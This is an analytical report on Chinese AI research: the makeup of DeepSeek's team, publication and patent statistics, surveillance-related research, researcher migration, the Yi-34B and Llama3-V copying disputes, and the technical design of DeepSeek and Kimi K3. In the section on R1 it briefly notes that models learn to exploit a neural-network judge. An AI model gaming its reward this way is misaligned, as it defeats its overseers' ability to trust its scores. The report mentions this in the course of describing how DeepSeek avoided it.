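The study also compares DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. A researcher with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each.

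| Group | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| The 31 who worked on all five DeepSeek papers | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than the press suggested, which is convincing for the core group of 31. They also argue that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better established academically than OpenAI's staff, but the evidence is weak. The typical author on OpenAI's o1 has more citations than the typical DeepSeek author. OpenAI also publishes little of its research, so citation counts for its staff probably understate their ability.

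OpenAlex records only the institutions that researchers name in their publications, so someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything appears to have had an entirely Chinese career. It also seems to merge the records of people who share a name. The American affiliations it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a cancer hospital in Texas and, as one author's current employer, Boston Children's Hospital. Merged records make the team look more international and more cited than it is, so the true share with purely Chinese careers may be above 55%.

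In June 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. The share who had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions was almost the same, at 145 of 271 (53.5%). But this group included ten core members, down from 14 a year earlier, even though the core team should be the same 31 people. A change in the records or the method is a more likely explanation than a few members having gone abroad in the meantime. The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

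Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes beyond what these data support when it describes R1 as the work of a team "entirely educated in China". A 2026 analysis in The Economist makes the narrower claim that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. That is compatible with the Hoover study, since a research visit creates a foreign affiliation but not a degree.

### Papers, patents and models

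China leads on most measures of AI research volume, and the United States leads on several measures of influence. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's 2026 index, except for the last row, which is The Economist's count for NeurIPS, the largest AI conference.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
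| The 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| NeurIPS papers by location of lead author, 2025 | 2,152 | 1,810 |

Other counts also put China first in research. The Australian think tank ASPI looks only at the most-cited 10% of papers in each field. Its online magazine, The Strategist, reports a clear Chinese lead in computer vision and generative AI for 2020 to 2024. Digital Science, which runs a research database, found that China published more AI research in 2024 than the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). But in Stanford HAI's data, Europe and the United States together are slightly ahead of China. The two databases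 cover different publications, and many publications in Stanford HAI's database have no known country.

Volume is a poor guide to influence. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of publications gives a rough measure of how often others cite its average paper:

China: 20.6 / 17.8 ≈ 1.2

United States: 12.6 / 7.3 ≈ 1.7

By this measure, the average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The gap is closing among the 100 most-cited publications, where China's number rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024 while the American number fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

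Citation counts can also mislead, because researchers tend to cite people in their own country. Stanford HAI finds a strong home bias in patents, where most citations are domestic. If the same is true of papers, a country with a huge research community will collect many citations even if foreigners ignore its work.

China's share of new AI patents was under 20% in 2015, so most of its patents have had little time to attract citations. This explains only part of the American lead. When Stanford HAI tracked patents for up to ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese patents remained uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. Patent rules also differ between countries, so a grant in China is not equivalent to one in the United States.

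All of these counts exclude unpublished work, an omission that matters most for the leading American laboratories. Companies developed about 92% of the notable models of 2025, but only six of the 100 most-cited publications of 2024 came from companies alone, down from 19 in 2022. According to The Economist, America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. These differences in who publishes therefore explain part of China's lead at NeurIPS.

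Counting notable models avoids this problem but gives more weight to companies that release many of them. OpenAI had 19 in 2025, and Alibaba had 11 of China's 30.

### How much of the research is about surveillance

The Taipei Times (2021) reported that more than half of the 2020 papers by Chinese teams were in computer vision and pattern recognition, the fields "most used in surveillance". But computer vision also includes software that reads medical scans or steers cars, so a paper in the field may have nothing to do with surveillance.

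A better test comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) analysed about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. The researchers used one language model to pick out these papers from a much larger collection, and another to extract the task each paper addressed, such as "object detection", from its title and abstract. They then reviewed the most common and fastest-growing tasks by hand and chose six that could help a state watch its population. They searched for these six under 39 terms, because authors use several names for the same task.

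About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, dealt with at least one of the six. China's share of these papers grew from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. ID Tech Wire's *China Outpaces West in Surveillance Research, Report Suggests* gives the share for each task:

| Task | China's share of papers, 2015–19 |
|---|---|
| Recognising the same person on different cameras | 56% |
| Counting people in crowds | 46% |
| Detecting attempts to fool face recognition | 42% |
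| Face recognition | 39% |
| Recognising actions, such as running | 35% |
| Recognising emotions | 32% |

China produced by far the most computer vision research on surveillance, but it also produced the most computer vision research overall. Surveillance tasks appeared in 6% of Chinese computer vision papers in 2019, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Acharya and colleagues concluded that Chinese computer vision was not unusually focused on surveillance.

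Chinese AI research did lean towards computer vision, which made up 39% of it, compared with 30% worldwide. Combining the two figures gives surveillance's approximate share of all AI papers:

China: 0.39 × 0.06 ≈ 2.3%

World: 0.30 × 0.055 ≈ 1.7%

Chinese researchers therefore wrote somewhat more about surveillance than the world average, but around 98% of their AI papers were about something else.

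The study may miss some Chinese surveillance research because it covers only papers in English. Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, found that researchers affiliated with those forces publish the overwhelming majority of their AI work in Chinese, and that computer vision is their most active subfield. Classified work and unpublished company research are also missing. The choice of tasks matters less, since the worldwide share stayed below 7% even when Acharya and colleagues added papers that mentioned general terms such as "video surveillance".

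*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; revised version published in *Nature*, 2025) uses a much broader definition and reports a very different number. It examines patents that cite papers from the leading computer vision conference. Among the papers from the 2010s that any patent cited, 79% had at least one citation from a patent containing surveillance-related words. This does not contradict the 6%, because many of those papers describe general techniques that are useful for surveillance among other things. The finding also isn't specific to China. According to ScienceBlog, the United States produced more of these papers than the next several countries combined, and Microsoft was the leading institution.

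Computer vision was once China's main strength in the most influential research. CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* found that the United States led in the top 1% of AI papers by citations when computer vision was excluded. No newer count by surveillance task seems to be public, but ASPI's data also put China ahead in generative AI, which suggests that its strengths have since broadened.

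CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* reports another sign of breadth from Stanford HAI's index. In 2025, Chinese researchers had 812 papers on responsible AI accepted at selected conferences, compared with 394 for Americans. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. The sudden reversal may partly reflect a change in the sample, but it would be unlikely if most Chinese AI researchers worked on surveillance.

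### Where researchers study and work

In 2019, the think tank MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, began tracking the careers of NeurIPS authors. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for their country of origin. MacroPolo repeated the study in 2022 and has since closed. The Economist applied its method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference.

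| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of Chinese graduates who are in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Share of US-based authors with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The last row shows how much American AI research depends on people who studied in China. In 2025, US institutions had as many authors with a Chinese first degree as with an American one. But the 2025 figures imply that about 22% of authors with a Chinese first degree work in the United States (0.32 × 0.35 / 0.50), down from 56% in 2019.

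Tsinghua is the most important university in these data. Its graduates made up 4% of the authors in 2025, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American institution. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua was also the most common affiliation on accepted papers, ahead of Google. People from Tsinghua also founded Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua before taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

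It is less clear which country has more AI researchers in total. Stanford HAI puts the United States first, with about 220,000 AI authors and inventors, but its data leave out China. Digital Science counts about 30,000 AI researchers in China and says this is more than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The two organisations clearly define a researcher differently, so their totals can't be compared.

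Chinese-born researchers are prominent at the American companies that publish least. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers, seven of them born in China, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Low (2025). The Economist traced 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree. The 483 include marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

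### Who stays and who returns

Most Chinese researchers who were established in America have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those who returned were influential, and included Yang and five people who became professors at top Chinese universities.

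In the Hoover study, by contrast, most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience ended up back in China. But Zegart and Johnston drew their sample from a Chinese company's author lists, which were unlikely to include people who had settled in America, so the study cannot show how many Chinese researchers the United States loses.

Chinese researchers who study abroad have become more likely to return. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2019, and 28% in 2025. The second figure may be too high, since Chinese researchers who join secretive American laboratories often stop publishing and drop out of the count. Fewer people now leave China in the first place, which is a larger change than the rise in returns.

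American visa policy is one likely cause. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays and new restrictions on student visas from 2018, along with prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China.

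The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of these policies. The share of Chinese graduates who were in China rose fastest between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic closed borders. Chinese companies and universities were also becoming much better places to do AI research, and one government recruitment scheme now offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000).

Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Its data leave out talent in China, so the fall suggests that the United States has become less attractive to foreigners in general.

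The full effect of visa policy may take years to appear. MacroPolo (2019) warned that the careers of people who had already graduated were a lagging indicator. The 87 who stayed had all reached the United States by 2019, so their choices are weak evidence of how students decide where to apply today.

### New directions or refinements

*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the Stanford Review, a Stanford student newspaper, argues that Chinese researchers mostly improved ideas from elsewhere until about 2021 but no longer do. It points out that American papers outnumbered Chinese ones by five to one at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2021, and that the numbers were almost equal by 2025.

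Acceptance at a conference such as NeurIPS shows that reviewers found something new in a paper, but most new results are small. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and only a handful can have opened a new line of research. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of that year's top papers, and Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited publications of 2024. These are better evidence of China's research strength than conference acceptances.

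The Stanford Review's other example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network by Tsinghua graduates that solves puzzles by passing information between a slow and a fast component. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests the model had done well on, later found that this two-part design added little compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and that repeatedly refining the answer helped much more. The model was still original, but its central idea was less important than its admirers first thought.

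The article exaggerates when it calls such innovation from China "inconceivable" four years earlier. In 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input rather than replacing it. This made very deep networks practical to train, and nearly every large language model now uses the idea. All four had studied at Chinese universities, although an American company paid for the work.

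There is also plenty of evidence of Chinese researchers refining existing methods. Acharya and colleagues describe "Bag of Tricks", the most-cited 2019 paper on recognising people across cameras, by researchers at several top Chinese institutes. It got its results mainly by combining existing general training methods. Promotion rules that reward conference papers may encourage this kind of project, because it is quicker and safer than trying to start a new field.

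Originality may also depend on the age of a field. Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, says in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that China is more likely to lead in new technologies, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as chips. Generative AI is new, and Chinese researchers began working on it while many of its basic methods were still unsettled.

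## Copied and original work in Yi-34B and DeepSeek

In November 2023, developers found that Yi-34B, one of China's strongest language models, used the same design as Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had founded Yi-34B's maker, 01.AI, earlier that year. TechNode (2023) reported that a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit had recently valued the start-up at $1 billion. The model had 34 billion parameters and topped a leaderboard for open models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

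The discovery began on Hugging Face, where a developer with the username ehartford thanked 01.AI for an "excellent model" and pointed out that it had exactly Llama's architecture except for two renamed components. The developer asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that Yi would work with the many tools already written for Llama.

### What 01.AI reused

A neural network's architecture specifies which calculations the network performs, in what order, and how many numbers each step handles. It doesn't include the weights, which are learned in training, so models with the same architecture can still differ greatly.

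The two renamed components rescale the numbers inside each layer to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. Llama's code calls them "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", while Yi's called them "ln1" and "ln2". The names don't affect the calculations.

01.AI probably trained its own weights. Yi's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, was new and had twice the vocabulary of Llama's. Meta had released general-purpose Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but none with 34 billion. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, 01.AI also assembled its own English and Chinese dataset and built its data-processing and training systems from scratch. EleutherAI's account relies partly on 01.AI's own technical report, but nobody in the Hugging Face discussion produced evidence of copied weights.

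Richard Lin, who ran 01.AI's open-source work, apologised and agreed to change the names. He said the team had renamed parts of the code for experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company told the South China Morning Post that it had not meant to hide where the design came from (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*). Renaming two components would have done little to hide this, since the code was public, but 01.AI could have avoided the suspicion by crediting Llama at the start. It later added a credit to its documentation.

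Some users thought the company had also broken Meta's licence, which covers Meta's code as well as its weights and forbids using either to improve a competing language model. A contributor to Hugging Face's software replied that its widely used version of the Llama code was not subject to that licence. The disagreement was about who had written the code, since anyone may build a network with the same published design.

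### Where Llama's design came from

In February 2024, the New York Times presented Yi as an example of Chinese dependence on American technology. EleutherAI answered that Meta hadn't invented the main features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer of 2017:

| Feature | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Slightly improves the quality of each layer's output | Google, 2020 |
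| Rotary position embeddings | Help the network track how far apart two tokens are | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
| Pre-norm | Rescales numbers before each step, which makes training more reliable | Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Grouped-query attention | Reduces the memory needed to run the model | Google, 2023 |

EleutherAI is not neutral, because it helped to popularise rotary embeddings and its own early models had similar compatibility problems. But the origins in the table are public record, and they support its argument that 01.AI was following normal practice. Yi shows that a Chinese company could train a strong model from a standard design, but it doesn't show that the company could improve on that design.

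### DeepSeek's mixture of experts

DeepSeek did change the design. It introduced most of its architectural ideas in V2, in May 2024, and used them in a larger model, V3, that December. R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, is V3 with further training.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention step lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

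A small component called the router makes the choice. It gives every expert *i* a score *sᵢ* for the token, picks the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = *E*₀(*x*) + Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *Eᵢ* is a chosen expert, and *E*₀ is a shared expert that processes every token. The weight *gᵢ* is the expert's score divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores. If the router picks two experts with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43.

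In most of its layers, V3 has 256 experts besides the shared one, and each token uses eight of them. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The router and the experts learn together which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigns the experts subjects like law or chemistry.

Google researchers had published the basic method for language models in 2017, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the transformer version to Google's GShard of 2020, which had more than 600 billion parameters. DeepSeek's main change was to use many small experts instead of a few large ones. Choosing two of 16 experts for each token allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of the 64 pieces allows about 4.4 billion, with the same amount of calculation. The shared expert had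 a precedent in 2022 work by Microsoft researchers.

V3 also had a new way to spread work evenly among the experts. A router tends to choose a few experts too often, leaving the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but this can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score, which is used only to choose experts. The training program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

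### A smaller attention memory

DeepSeek's most original architectural idea was probably multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in V2. In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results as weights for mixing their values. Many units called heads do this in parallel.

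To avoid recomputing the old keys and values for every new word, the system stores them. This memory grows with the length of the text and limits how many users one chip can serve. DeepSeek's method compresses the information for each token into one short list *c* and stores that instead:

*c* = *W*(down) × *h*

*k* = *W*(key) × *c*  and  *v* = *W*(value) × *c*

Here *h* is the token's representation when it enters the attention step, and the *W*s are grids of learned weights. The first shrinks *h*, and the other two recover the keys and values for all the heads from the result. A short extra key records the token's position. The system can merge some of these multiplications, so it doesn't have to rebuild every key in full.

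V3 has 128 heads, each with 128 numbers per key and per value. Ordinary attention would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 512 for *c* and 64 for the position, or 576 in total. Over 61 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the difference is large:

| Method | Numbers per token and layer | Memory for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
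| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | about 510 GB |
| Grouped-query attention with eight groups | 2,048 | about 32 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | about 9 GB |

Google's grouped-query attention had already saved most of this memory by making several heads share the same keys and values. DeepSeek's compression saved more and still gave each head its own keys and values.

### Learning from a group of answers

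After pre-training, developers can improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It needs a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes that network.

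In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer competes with the others. If answer *i* gets reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a hard question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are therefore

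right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have got only about +0.6, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a later variant that discards groups like these.

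GRPO also limits how far the model can move at once. In simplified form, it maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*) − *β* × drift

where *ρᵢ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within set limits. With *ε* at 0.2, for example, training gains nothing more from a good answer once it has become 20% likelier. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. The clipping comes from PPO, and comparing an attempt with the average of others is an older idea too. DeepSeek's contribution was a simple combination that works for large language models and costs less to run.

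GRPO's first gains were modest, raising a small model's score on a competition mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported far larger gains. DeepSeek started with the pre-trained version of V3 and trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, because DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit a neural network used as a judge.

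R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, in which the model produced about 5.3 million answers. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on general tasks.

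OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length. It kept the details secret, so DeepSeek knew the direction but had to work out a method, which it then published. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired, to some degree, almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but even if it did, GRPO and latent attention would still be DeepSeek's own work.

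### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became almost as famous for its price as for its design. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

As heise online's *DeepSeek* explains, the rent is hypothetical. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, on which the work would have taken about 57 days. At an illustrative $30,000 each, buying the chips alone would have cost $61 million.

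The figure covers only V3's official training. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, hardware purchases and data collection. The $294,000 cost given for R1 likewise covers only its additional training.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* criticises the public for treating $5.6 million as the price of building such a model, but credits DeepSeek with engineering that only three to five other laboratories had done well. A company repeating the work would need the final training run and either the failed experiments or the knowledge gained from them.

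The number is still useful for comparing one training run with another. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, on a similar amount of text. Most of that difference follows from the mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

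Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

Meta's model therefore needed about 11 times as much arithmetic, and the two companies did almost the same amount of it per chip-hour. DeepSeek saved money mainly because its model uses fewer parameters per token. Nearly matching Meta's output per chip-hour was also an achievement, because a mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips and the H800 has slower connections than the chips Meta used. DeepSeek partly made up for this by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster.

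### American and Korean borrowing from China

In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. It closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest had released earlier that month. According to Caixin Global (2024), a GitHub user revealed on 2 June that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. The South China Morning Post reports that the two students admitted their architecture was "very similar". They apologised on X and, according to Inside Higher Ed, admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. Chinese state media used the case to denigrate American research culture.

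The evidence suggests that the Llama3-V team reused a trained model as well as its design. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist and co-founder of ModelBest, said that his group had trained its model on unpublished scans of ancient writing on bamboo strips. In SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, he says that Llama3-V could read the same writing and made the same mistakes. Liu was an interested party, but a team that had trained its own weights would be very unlikely to reproduce those mistakes. Taking another group's trained model without credit is more serious than what 01.AI did.

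Liu told Yicai Global that the Chinese model was itself based on an American one, Meta's Llama 3, as its name also made clear. Within about six weeks, developers in Beijing had built on Meta's work and developers in California had used the result.

By 2026, large American companies were openly using Chinese models in their products. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that Nvidia published in a 4-bit number format designed for its chips. Dell offers Kimi K3 in its model catalogue, on a page that includes Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and lists a Dell server with Nvidia chips that can run the model. Both companies sell hardware and benefit when customers have good free models to run on it, so their support doesn't mean they consider the Chinese models the best available.

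Chinese designs have also spread without the weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government project to develop "sovereign" AI. The model has the same number of layers and experts as DeepSeek-V3, and the same internal dimensions. Its developers also chose 64 attention heads after studying Moonshot's findings. Yi drew heavy criticism for this kind of reuse, though here the source design is Chinese.

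### Kimi K3

Moonshot also started from DeepSeek's design. Its K2 model of July 2025 kept latent attention but had more experts and half as many attention heads. jianyuh (2025) explains in *Read on Kimi-K2* that doubling the heads would have increased the computation needed for long texts by 83% while reducing the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. *Kimi K2* (2025) presents a more stable version of Muon, a training method that American researchers had introduced the year before.

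K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, departs further from DeepSeek's design:

| Model | Layers | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts (used per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 (8) |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 61 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 384 (8) |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 61 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 (8) |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 93 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 896 (16) |

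Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits two main architectural changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, along with a sparser mixture of experts. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a table *S* whose size is fixed. For each new token, the network corrects the table:

*u* = *β*(*v* − (*DS*)ᵀ*k*)

*S* (new) = *DS* + *kuᵀ*

*D* makes older information fade. For the key *k*, the table currently returns (*DS*)ᵀ*k* and should return *v*. The network adds a correction in proportion to the difference, with *β* controlling its strength. A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 also keeps some layers with latent attention, which can look up any earlier token.

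*Kimi K3* (2026), by the American research company SemiAnalysis, traces this method through several earlier ones. DeltaNet introduced the correction step, and Gated DeltaNet, by researchers at MIT and Nvidia, added a single rate of fading. Moonshot's version lets different parts of the table fade at different rates. It is a real improvement, but it refines existing work rather than starting a new line of research.

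Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. Ordinary residual networks keep a running total of the layers' outputs, in which the contributions of early layers can get lost. In K3, a layer can instead give more weight to the earlier results it needs:

input to a layer = *α*₀*v*₀ + *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + …

The *v*s are earlier results, and the *α*s are weights that add up to 1. To limit the data that chips have to exchange, Moonshot groups the layers into blocks and applies the weights to whole blocks.

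Outsiders could check the design once Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the published configuration has 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with latent attention. The arrangement is the same as in Kimi Linear, a much smaller model Moonshot built to test the idea. The memory for most of K3's layers therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text, as Moonshot's description implies.

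The benefit is harder to confirm. Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure includes gains from better data and training methods. SemiAnalysis puts the gain from Attention Residuals in blocks at 1.25 times. If that holds at K3's size and the gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of two. An independent test would require training large models with and without each change, which few organisations can afford.

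K3 also has 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and about three times as many as K2, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) argues that K3's wins over some American models would not be architecturally impressive if those models are smaller, as some may be. American companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so we can't tell from K3's test scores how much of its strength comes from Moonshot's design.

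## The dispute over training on American models' answers

American companies and security agencies attribute part of K3's strength to training on American models' answers. They accuse Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this in breach of the model owners' terms.

### From probabilities to answers

Distillation began as a way to make large models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher gives each possible answer *k* a score *sₖ*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

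*pₖ* = exp(*sₖ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens it could write next. *T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 8% and Melbourne at 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 69%, 21% and 10%. The student then learns more from the wrong answers, whose probabilities show how close each is to being right by the teacher's estimate. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives a similar example from image recognition, where high probabilities for several labels suggest that a picture is a borderline case.

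The student's loss has two parts. In the form used in *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020), it is

*L* = (1 − *λ*) × *L*(correct answer) + *λ* × *T*² × Σ *qₖ* log(*qₖ*/*pₖ*)

The first part penalises the student for giving the correct answer a low probability. The sum measures how far the student's probabilities *p* are from the teacher's *q* at the same temperature, and is zero when they are identical. *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. The factor *T*² keeps a high temperature from weakening the teacher's influence on the student's weights.

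A developer can use this method with its own models or with open-weight ones. Customers of a paid service usually get only the text of an answer, so their student has to treat that text as an ordinary training document:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the question and *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but it is now the usual one.

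A single sampled answer, such as "Canberra", doesn't show the student model what probability the teacher model gave to "Sydney". The student would need hundreds of answers to the same question to estimate the teacher's probabilities. But a long answer can show how the teacher divides up a problem, tests a program or corrects a mistake, so written-out reasoning is especially valuable. A customer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

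### What the student has to bring

DeepSeek provided a good test of sampled-answer distillation when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares the models' scores, in per cent, on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
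| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

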